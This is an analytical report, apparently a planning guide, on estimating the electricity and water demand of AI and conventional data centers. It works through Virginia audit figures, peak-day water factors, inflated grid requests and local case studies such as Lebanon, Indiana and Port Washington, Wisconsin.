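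The claim that 83% of buildings use little water is a fair description of the typical Virginia data center building in 2023, but it doesn't show how much of the industry's water the other 17% use. According to JLARC, one building used 243 million gallons that year, about a tenth of the industry's total. That is about 666,000 gallons a day, as much as 37 large offices use at the US average of 18,000 gallons a day each. Suppose 83 of 100 buildings use 5 million gallons a year each and the other 17 use 50 million each. The 17 would use two-thirds of the water (850 of 1,265 million gallons), and it would still be true that 83% of the buildings use little.

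The audit also measured individual buildings rather than whole campuses. If a company put ten buildings on one site, each using as much water as an office building, the site would need 180,000 gallons a day from a single water system.

New sites are much larger than the buildings in the 2023 data. According to a JLARC presentation, the largest new data centers draw 100 to over 200 MW, and planned campuses are expected to draw well over 1,000 MW. Suppose a campus of that size has an average IT load of 500 MW. At a WUE of 0.10, it would consume about 116 million gallons a year, as much as 18 large offices use. At 1.36, it would consume about 1.6 billion gallons, three-quarters of the 2.1 billion that Virginia's whole data center industry used in 2023. A campus designed for almost no evaporation, like the AI campus planned in Wisconsin, could use far less than either amount, so size alone does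 not determine water use. Water demand on a campus's hottest days would be higher than these averages.

Statewide shares can mislead in the same way, by hiding local differences. Data centers accounted for less than 0.5% of Virginia's water withdrawals in 2023, and more than a third of the water they used was reclaimed. But at the six water utilities JLARC reviewed, data centers' share of water use, excluding reclaimed water, ranged from 0.2% to 21%.

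The 2023 figures will also cover a shrinking share of the industry. Virginia has 371 operating data centers and another 438 planned, according to the Associated Press report *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (Insurance Journal, 2026). If developers built them all, today's data centers would make up less than half of the total.

Officials can avoid the comparison with offices by asking for the proposed site's own water estimate. JLARC found that local planners and government attorneys in Virginia disagreed about whether state law let them consider such estimates in zoning decisions. It recommended that the legislature expressly authorize local governments to require them.

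### Crediting AI with everything

The opposite error is to attribute every increase in data centers' electricity or water use to AI. Mellars, for example, calls AI facilities "the documented cause" of the renewed growth in data centers' demand for power and water. The Berkeley Lab report he relies on gives a more mixed account:

| US servers, approximate TWh | 2014 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
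| AI servers | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Conventional servers | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| All servers | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Conventional servers' electricity use doubled in nine years, or about 8% a year, and this growth accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total increase. Their share may have been slightly larger, because the 2026 update lowered the lab's estimates of AI's electricity use for recent years. The number of conventional servers also grew. The country had 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and 26.7 million servers without accelerators in 2024, a few of which do AI work.

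The flat electricity use of the 2010s is therefore a poor guide to conventional data centers too. Total use stayed level from 2010 to 2016 because efficiency gains offset the growth in computing, but they no longer offset all of it. A utility that separated out AI and assumed zero growth for the rest would underestimate its load.

The same problem arises with water when people treat hyperscale as another word for AI. Hyperscale and colocation sites consumed about 55 billion liters on site in 2023, 84% of the 66 billion liters consumed at all US data centers. Their servers used about 80 TWh, almost 80% of server electricity use, and AI servers accounted for about 40 TWh of that. If AI and conventional servers needed the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour, AI's share would be about 28 billion liters, half the amount people might attribute to AI by counting all 55 billion. This 2023 estimate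 may not hold today, since AI's share of the load has grown.

This error is most common with company totals. A writer might attribute all of Microsoft's 168% rise in energy use since 2020 to AI. A starting date that matches the release of ChatGPT is another warning sign, because conventional use was already rising.

### The case for combining

Combined figures are right for measuring demand on a shared substation, water main or river, which has to serve every connected building whatever kind of computing it does. In Virginia's 2026 groundwater study, described in the Insurance Journal article, scientists tested whether a hypothetical data center could get a permit to pump from the state's eastern aquifer. They concluded that one with evaporative cooling was unlikely to find a reliable supply anywhere in the region, and that the same applied to "any comparable water user". A regulator protecting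 that aquifer needs the sum of all withdrawals. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* makes a similar point about clusters of large data centers, which together can need as much as a small town.

Electricity prices also depend on total demand. The IEA says new load can raise prices where supply is tight, because it triggers investment in power plants and lines. Where there is spare capacity, new load can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Neither effect depends on whether the customer trains models or hosts websites, except that AI sites tend to be larger and come online faster.

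Omaar and Pasricha go further and argue that policy should address specific harms, such as higher bills or a less reliable grid, not AI data centers as a category. They point out that data centers account for less than 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. The argument about harms is reasonable, but the global share is a misleading combined figure for an American utility. Smith and colleagues put data centers' share of the growth in US demand at about a third, and it will be higher still in places such as Northern Virginia.

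Combining also makes sense because separate data are scarce, and an estimated split is less certain than the total. If a utility's meters show 100 MW and an analyst estimates that AI uses 40 MW, give or take 10, then conventional use is 60 MW, give or take 10. The conventional figure could be off by a sixth, while the total has only the meters' small error. The split doesn't help someone who needs only the total.

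### The case for separating

Mellars argues that AI and conventional data centers differ in design and purpose, citing their rack density, cooling and load patterns, and how often operators replace the hardware. A local government that sees only the term "data center" cannot tell whether a proposal resembles the buildings of the 2010s or the fast-growing campuses of the 2020s.

Mellars also objects when developers defend an AI campus by saying that modern life needs data centers. That defense relies on people's dependence on streaming, email and cloud storage, which grew up in a different kind of facility, the conventional data center. He is right that the importance of email proves nothing about a particular AI campus, but AI now also runs inside search engines and business software, so the line between the old services and the new ones is less clear than he suggests.

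Two other parts of his case are weaker. Berkeley Lab distinguishes conventional servers from AI servers, but Mellars applies the distinction to whole buildings, many of which contain both. A two-way split can also hide large differences among conventional data centers. In a 2021 study that Mellars himself cites, Siddik, Shehabi and Marston found that small in-house data centers used nearly six times as much water per unit of computing as hyperscale sites. A council comparing a new AI campus with "conventional data centers" would get very different answers depending on which of the two it meant.

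Masanet recommends that studies covering both AI and traditional data centers report the water use of each separately, so that other researchers can compare results even when the studies cover different things. Readers can add separate figures together, but they can't work out the separate figures from a total alone. Only about half of the 31 studies he reviewed reported their results in full detail.

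### A rule for choosing

A combined figure for AI and conventional computing is enough when only the total matters, but the two need separate figures when the answer depends on how their mix will change or on one particular building.

A combined total is enough to check whether a substation can carry tonight's load or to report last year's withdrawals from a river. Forecasting load or withdrawals five years ahead requires separate estimates for AI and conventional data centers, added together only at the end, because the two grow at different rates. Judging whether a country's data centers have become more efficient also requires separate figures, or an average that holds the mix of AI and conventional sites constant.

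If the developer of a proposed building can supply design figures, those are better than either the combined average or the average for the building's category. The category average is then useful mainly as a check. For example, if a developer proposes an AI campus with a PUE of 1.5, the lab's average of 1.145 for US sites serving AI equipment is a reason to ask why the proposed figure is so much higher.

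When the split between AI and conventional use is uncertain, a range is better than no split. Suppose that data centers in a region used 10 TWh last year, that AI's share was between 25% and 40%, and that the 2025 growth rates of 50% for AI and 6% for conventional use continue for one more year. The total would reach 11.7 TWh at the lower share (2.5 × 1.5 + 7.5 × 1.06) and 12.4 TWh at the higher share. Better information about the split could therefore narrow the utility's forecast by up to 0.7 TWh. The metered total also provides a check on separate estimates of AI and conventional use from different sources, since they cannot both be right if they add up to more than the meters recorded.

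## Forecasting demand on a local grid and water system

An official reviewing a proposed data center needs forecasts of its annual use and its highest single-day demand for both electricity and water. The annual totals show how much power the utility will have to buy and how much water the site will take from local sources. The single-day peaks determine how large the substation, pipes and treatment plant must be. A developer's application may instead give only a grid connection in megawatts and a water allocation in gallons per day, and both can be far above what the site will normally use.

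### What to ask the developer

Most of the inputs have to come from the developer, and the official can ask for them in this order:

1. What kind of computing will the site do? The share of the IT load that accelerated servers will draw, and how much of that will be training, determine how close to full power the site will run.
2. What will the IT load be when the whole site is complete? The first phase may be a small part of it. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the first phase of a Google project gets 2 MGD of water, and the finished project could get 8 MGD.
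3. How fast will the load grow? Operators fill data centers with servers gradually, so the forecast needs a figure for each year.
4. How will heat leave the building, and at what outdoor temperature will the cooling equipment start to evaporate water?
5. What are the highest daily water withdrawal, wastewater flow and power draw? All three can peak on the same hot day.
6. Will the power come from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both?
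7. How much more power could the site take later? AI servers are quickly becoming denser, so an operator could refill the same hall with machines that draw far more. The power and cooling equipment sets the limit, and the developer knows what maximum it is designing for.

Meta's agreement with the city of Lebanon, Indiana, lists a peak of 8 million gallons per day (MGD) and an average of 4 MGD. Han and colleagues calculate that the campus would average no more than 1.27 MGD if it withdrew water at the same rate as Meta's existing US sites. They suspect that the 4 MGD is a placeholder that keeps larger withdrawals legal in case the company changes its cooling design. An official should therefore record both the expected use and the most that the contract allows.

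### Why a grid request overstates use

Operators ask for more grid capacity than they need because they want spare equipment for failures and maintenance. Because data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, Smith and colleagues double the average draw in their national forecast for 2030:

649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 74 GW average draw

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of connection capacity

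The result depends heavily on the 50% rate, which operators are trying to raise by improving power systems and shifting demand. At 60%, the same electricity use would need only about 123 GW.

Electricity use can also rise without any new request to the utility, as in Berkeley Lab's high inference case, where the same machines are used more heavily. A local customer's consumption could likewise rise by a fifth without the utility receiving an application beforehand.

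Suppose a site's IT equipment draws an average of 100 MW and its PUE is 1.15. The whole site then draws an average of 115 MW and uses 1,007 GWh a year. At the 50% rate, its developer would request a connection of about 230 MW. A forecaster who treated that request as a constant load would predict 2,015 GWh, twice the actual use. The utility also needs the developer's estimate of the highest draw. It can't plan its wires around the 115 MW average, because the site will sometimes draw more and may be entitled to all 230 MW.

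The IEA warns that customers in some places could pay higher prices if utilities invest to meet forecast data center load that doesn't arrive as planned. One remedy it suggests is a "non-firm" connection, which lets a data center connect sooner if its operator agrees to use less power when the grid is short.

### Requests for projects that nobody builds

A developer looking for one site may apply to several utilities. If it wants a 300 MW campus and applies in four places, each utility records a request for 300 MW, and a regional forecaster who adds them up gets 1,200 MW. Tanner and colleagues estimate that developers request five to ten times more capacity than they will build. That estimate covers both this double counting and projects that fail for lack of money or tenants.

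A regional planner can use that ratio to discount a long list of requests. If developers build between a tenth and a fifth of what they request, 10,000 MW of requests would become 1,000 to 2,000 MW of data centers. The same discount doesn't work for a town with a single 300 MW proposal, because it gives 30 to 60 MW when the town will probably get either a large campus or nothing. The town needs a forecast for each outcome and evidence about which is more likely.

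The best evidence that a project will be built is money the developer has already committed, such as payments for land, transformers or new water mains. A signed tenant is also evidence, because a speculative developer may not have one. Announcements are much weaker evidence. Most of the on-site gas projects the IEA tracks by satellite had not broken ground.

### Why small global shares become large local ones

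Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 5% of US electricity, but more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. They use 1.6% of Europe's electricity, but over 20% of Ireland's. Developers favor places with cheap power, fast internet links and tax incentives, and nearly half of US capacity is in five regional clusters.

The same percentage growth in data center electricity use raises total demand much more in some states than in others. Cooley and Shimabuku list 15 states that accounted for 80% of US data center power demand in 2023. Data centers' share of state electricity use ranged from 2.8% in New York to nearly 26% in Virginia. If data centers in both states used 20% more electricity and nothing else changed, total demand would rise by 5.2% in Virginia and 0.6% in New York.

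The effect is stronger for a small utility. The 100 MW data center in the earlier IEA illustration uses 482 GWh a year, roughly 0.01% of US electricity. If it connected to a rural utility that sells 1,000 GWh a year, it would raise that utility's sales by 48%. This situation is likely to become more common. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which 87% of existing US data centers were in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones were in rural areas.

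### Generating power on site

Some US developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas because grid connections take years. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could supply data centers with 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. A plant that has to follow a variable load without grid backup needs spare generators, and the agency estimates this extra capacity at 30% to 70% of demand. The 115 MW example site would need about 150 to 195 MW of generators.

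An official should allow for such a site applying for a grid connection later, because most data centers prefer one and gas turbines are scarce too. On-site generation also brings the power plant's emissions and noise into the community that hosts the data center, along with any demand for cooling water, which the water forecast has to include.

### Spare water capacity and the peak day

A water utility has to meet demand on the hottest day, with enough left over to fight a fire. It can offer a new customer either the physical capacity left above its current peak or the capacity it has not yet promised to anyone, whichever is smaller. Suppose a treatment plant can produce 10 million gallons per day (MGD), the town uses 6 MGD on its peak day, and the utility has promised customers a total of 9 MGD. The plant has 4 MGD of spare physical capacity, but the utility can offer only 1 MGD. California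 regulators can stop a utility from adding customers once it has promised all its capacity, even if actual use is much lower.

Pipes and pumps can reach capacity before the treatment plant does. Leesburg, Virginia, had enough water overall, but Microsoft agreed to pay $25 million for improvements to secure about 0.64 million gallons per day for its campus.

Han and colleagues collected evidence on how far data centers' highest daily water use exceeds their average:

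| Location | Peaking factor | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public water users | 1.5–2.5 | Typical range |
| The Dalles, Oregon (cooling towers) | 2.2 | Metered use in the zone that the data center dominates |
| Northern Virginia, all data centers | 3.5–3.7 | Estimate from a regional water study |
| West Des Moines, Iowa | at least 6.5 | Monthly bills, adjusted to a daily peak |
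| Leesburg, Virginia | about 8 or more | Water allocation compared with the operator's regional average |
| Prince William County, Virginia | 10 | Metered use in 2024 |
| Microsoft campus, Wisconsin | over 30 | Request compared with expected average use |

For West Des Moines, the researchers divided the data center's highest monthly use by its average monthly use, which gave 4.30. They then multiplied this ratio by 1.5, the minimum factor that California regulators use to convert a monthly average into a peak day. The Leesburg and Wisconsin figures are less direct because they are based on allocations, which usually include a reserve that the operator may never use.

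A site with a higher peaking factor can have a lower peak. Cooling towers run all year, so their peaking factor is low, but Han and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW IT load cooled this way needs about 2.5 million gallons per day (MGD) of capacity. A site that sprays water only on hot days has a higher factor but needs about 0.5 to 1 MGD. Officials should compare designs by gallons used on the peak day.

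### The estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*

From such figures, Han and colleagues estimated how much new water capacity US data centers will need by 2030. For hyperscale and colocation sites separately, they calculated:

capacity needed = IT electricity × WUE ÷ share of water consumed ÷ 365 × peaking factor

In the low-growth case, hyperscale sites use 188 TWh of IT electricity in 2030. At a WUE of 0.546, they consume about 27 billion gallons of water. Dividing by 0.77, the share of withdrawn water that they consume, gives 35 billion gallons withdrawn, or 96 MGD. Multiplying by a peaking factor of 4.5 gives a peak demand of 433 MGD. Colocation sites need another 570 MGD, for a total of 1,003 MGD. Subtracting the 306 MGD that data centers needed in 2024 leaves 697 MGD of new capacity.

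| Water use per kWh, 2024–2030 | New capacity, MGD | Value, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2024 level | 697–1,451 | 7–58 |
| Falls 5% a year | 431–972 | 4–39 |
| Falls 10% a year | 227–604 | 2–24 |

The value column assumes $10 million to $40 million per MGD, based on 17 water projects. The researchers compare the top row with New York City's supply of about 1,000 MGD, but the city's figure is a daily average, while the data center figure is capacity for peak days. In the same scenario, data centers would withdraw 223 to 402 MGD on an average day in 2030. That would be 0.6% to 1.1% of all public water withdrawals over the year.

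The peaking factor affects the result most directly, because the total is proportional to it. Han and colleagues started from the Northern Virginia estimate of about 3.6 and added a 25% reserve to reach 4.5. Without the reserve, the top row would be about 560 to 1,160 MGD. They consider 4.5 conservative, since single sites often have factors of 6 or more.

However, the same number looks high when checked against physical limits. Multiplying a WUE of 0.546 by 4.5 means that hyperscale sites would consume about 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour on the peak day, well above the ceiling of about 1.6 liters, at which evaporation removes all of a site's heat. The estimate is therefore better read as the capacity that operators might reserve than as the water they would draw. Han and colleagues note that a site's actual peak can be lower than its allocation, and that the hottest day falls on different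 dates in different regions.

The choice of WUE matters about as much as the growth rate. The new capacity would be 582 to 1,262 MGD with Berkeley Lab's modeled average. It would be 1,767 to 3,730 MGD with the higher WUE from another research group. Company reports are a better basis than either model, but they include little data on colocation, which accounts for 57% of the new capacity.

The growth rates come from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, whose projections end in 2028. Extended to 2030, they give 411 to 731 TWh of IT electricity that year. The newer reference case from Smith and colleagues gives about 477 TWh, which would put the top row's estimate at roughly 850 MGD.

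The study has had few independent tests. Akinade and colleagues repeat its national range and apply its peaking factors to individual sites, but Shaolei Ren co-wrote both papers. Metered data from Loudoun County, Virginia, offer a partial check. Data centers there, with an IT load of about 4,000 MW, withdrew 10.9 MGD on their peak day in 2024, or 0.27 MGD per 100 MW. This is about half the low end of the 0.5 to 2.5 MGD range that Han and colleagues give for evaporative cooling.

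Han and colleagues reply that most Loudoun sites use dry cooling, partly because the utility may not have had enough water for evaporative cooling. They call this "unmet" demand and estimate that the county's data centers would have needed 20 to 50 MGD if all had used evaporation, when the utility had less than 30 MGD to spare. Their argument is reasonable for a planner deciding whether to expand the water system, but a forecast of what a dry-cooled site will draw should use the metered figure.

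### A 100 MW site and a small town

Port Washington, Wisconsin, has about 12,000 residents and had less than 2 MGD of unused water capacity in 2024. Suppose a developer proposes a site there with an average IT load of 100 MW, a WUE of 0.3 and water sprays for hot days:

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity per day | 100,000 kW × 24 hours | 2.4 million kWh |
| Water consumed, average day | 2.4 million × 0.3 liters | 720,000 liters, or 0.19 MGD |
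| Water withdrawn, average day | 0.19 ÷ 0.75 | 0.25 MGD |
| Water withdrawn, peak day | 0.25 × 6 | 1.5 MGD |

The average withdrawal is about twice the median of the 65 facilities in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, and it would take an eighth of the town's spare capacity. The peak-day withdrawal of 1.5 MGD would take three-quarters of it. An official who saw only the annual total, about 93 million gallons, would not see this peak. The utility also has to keep a safety margin, so it might be unable to offer that much water.

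The peaking factor of 6 is probably close to the highest this site could reach. On the peak day it would consume 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the ceiling of about 1.6 liters. A factor of 10 would imply 3 liters, which is hard to explain in a cool climate, although researchers have measured monthly peaks above 9 liters per kilowatt-hour in Arizona. If the site used cooling towers all year, the peaking factor would be lower but the WUE would be much higher than 0.3.

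With dry cooling, the water problem nearly disappears, but the site needs more electricity on hot afternoons. Han and colleagues assume as a reference case that evaporative cooling lowers the peak PUE by 0.15. If the evaporative version's PUE were 1.15 on such an afternoon, the two designs would compare like this:

| | Evaporation on hot days | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water withdrawn, average day | 0.25 MGD | almost none |
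| Water withdrawn, peak day | 1.5 MGD | almost none |
| Power draw on a hot afternoon | 115 MW | 130 MW |
| Grid connection at twice that draw | 230 MW | 260 MW |

The dry version draws 15 MW more than the evaporative version and needs a grid connection 30 MW larger if the operator keeps the usual reserve. But if evaporation saved the 25% to 35% of power that technology companies claim for summer, the dry version could draw 153 to 177 MW, or 38 to 62 MW more than the evaporative version. A developer can settle the question by supplying the cooling equipment's rated power at the hottest outdoor temperature it has to handle.

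Neither design is clearly cheaper for the community as a whole. Water capacity costs $10 million to $40 million per MGD, so 1.5 MGD would cost $15 million to $60 million. Building power plants to supply 30 MW would cost about $37 million in the US South and $71 million in the Northeast, not counting long-distance power lines. The better choice therefore depends on whether the local water system or the local grid has more spare capacity.

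A site could also have both evaporative and dry cooling equipment and switch between them. Danelski, writing for the University of California, describes a proposal by Ren and his colleagues for data centers to use evaporative cooling when the grid is short of power and dry cooling when the water system is under stress. In a long heat wave, both systems may be under stress at once, so the contract would have to state which one takes priority.

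### How real sites turned out

By early 2026, several communities had granted large allocations, some had secured payment for upgrades, and at least one could not supply what a developer wanted.

| Site | Water requested or allocated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 8 MGD | Full supply due in 2031 |
| Botetourt County, Virginia (Google) | up to 8 MGD | About $300 million of works, which the operator would probably fund |
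| Port Washington, Wisconsin (Vantage, for OpenAI and Oracle) | 1.2 MGD | Developer funds upgrades of over $100 million |
| Newton County, Georgia | about 6 MGD | Existing system could not supply it |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 0.7 MGD | Dry cooling for AI servers, water for the others on hot days |

A state-backed project will bring 25 million gallons of water a day to a new industrial district in Lebanon, and Meta's share is 32%. The supply costs $560 million, and expanding wastewater treatment costs another $350 million. Akinade and colleagues estimate that the Meta campus's peak-day consumption at its current phase would equal 134% of the city's present water capacity, but only 25% of the planned supply. Meta says the campus will use no water for most of the year, but the city must still build enough capacity for the days when it does.

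News reports first described the 1.2 million gallons a day requested in Port Washington as cooling water for the hottest days, but the developer later told the state it was for fire protection. The pipes have to be the same size either way, but a fire reserve would add almost nothing to annual use. Officials should ask for separate figures for cooling, fire protection and staff use.

A developer's payments protect existing customers only if they cover the whole cost. In Newton County, where the water authority said it did not have enough water, officials expected rates to rise 33% over two years unless they found outside money, compared with about 2% in a normal year. In Louisiana, Amazon pledged up to $400 million for public water works in February 2026 and said its campuses would use only surplus water that the utility had verified.

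Money can't always solve a shortage of water itself, because it "can't buy more snowpack," as Ren told Danelski. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's water use more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024 and now accounts for about a third of the city's supply. The city wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land, which requires federal approval.

Some places have pushed operators toward dry cooling. Southern Nevada bans evaporative cooling in new developments. The West Des Moines utility said in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they cut peak water use substantially. The existing data center there was the utility's largest customer by annual volume in 2024 and 2025, although it uses little water in cool months.

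The same demand can be minor for a large utility. Akinade and colleagues divided data centers' peak-day water consumption by the host utility's capacity and found shares from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% in Lebanon. All the data centers in the Potomac basin around Washington, the densest cluster in the world, used about 1.9% of capacity, because three very large utilities serve the area.

Some of these ratios are uncertain because several sites have no published peaking factor. For Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, the researchers used 6.5, the value for Microsoft's West Des Moines site, and projected that demand would exceed the utility's capacity by 2029. With 2.5, their default for several other Google sites, that would happen about eight years later at their 13% growth rate.

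Forecasts for the whole country have sometimes been too high. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that US data centers would use 185 to 232 TWh that year, and Smith and colleagues now put the figure at 192 TWh, near the bottom of the range. Outsiders can rarely check local forecasts this way, because operators seldom publish their peak use and often treat allocations as confidential. A utility can compare the amounts its existing data center customers requested with their metered use. The ratio of metered use to requested amounts is better evidence about the next applicant than a national average, if the applicant plans a similar site.

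### Growth in places with AI sites and places with only conventional ones

The IEA projects that electricity use will triple at AI-focused data centers and rise 45% at other data centers between 2025 and 2030, according to Our World in Data. These are worldwide rates, so they are a better guide to whether demand will grow in a particular town than to how much it will grow.

A place that hosts AI sites should expect demand to grow in large steps. One new campus can add more load than decades of ordinary growth, and a canceled one leaves the utility with equipment it may not need. Demand at existing AI sites can also grow without new buildings as operators install denser hardware or keep their servers busier. The utility's plan should include a case with the campus, a case without it, and a later case in which the campus uses everything its contract allows.

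Growth at conventional sites is slower and easier to plan for. At the IEA's rate, 50 MW of conventional load in 2025 would reach about 73 MW in 2030. But in the Berkeley Lab figures that Han and colleagues use, servers outside hyperscale and colocation sites, such as those in companies' own computer rooms, use 7% to 8% less electricity each year. A town whose data centers are mostly of this kind may see its load shrink.

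Water demand could rise in one kind of place and fall in the other. If water use per kilowatt-hour fell 10% a year, it would be 41% lower after five years. Annual water use would then rise 77% where electricity use tripled (3 × 0.59 = 1.77) and fall 14% where electricity use rose 45% (1.45 × 0.59 = 0.86). Switching AI sites to dry cooling would cut their water use much further but raise their summer power peak. At sites that keep evaporative cooling for the hottest days, peak-day water demand could fall more slowly than annual use.

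A town with only conventional data centers today may later have AI ones, because a colocation company can rent an existing hall to an AI tenant. The local utility may first learn of this when the site requests a larger grid connection or more cooling water. It would learn earlier if it asked its data center customers each year how much accelerator load they plan to add.
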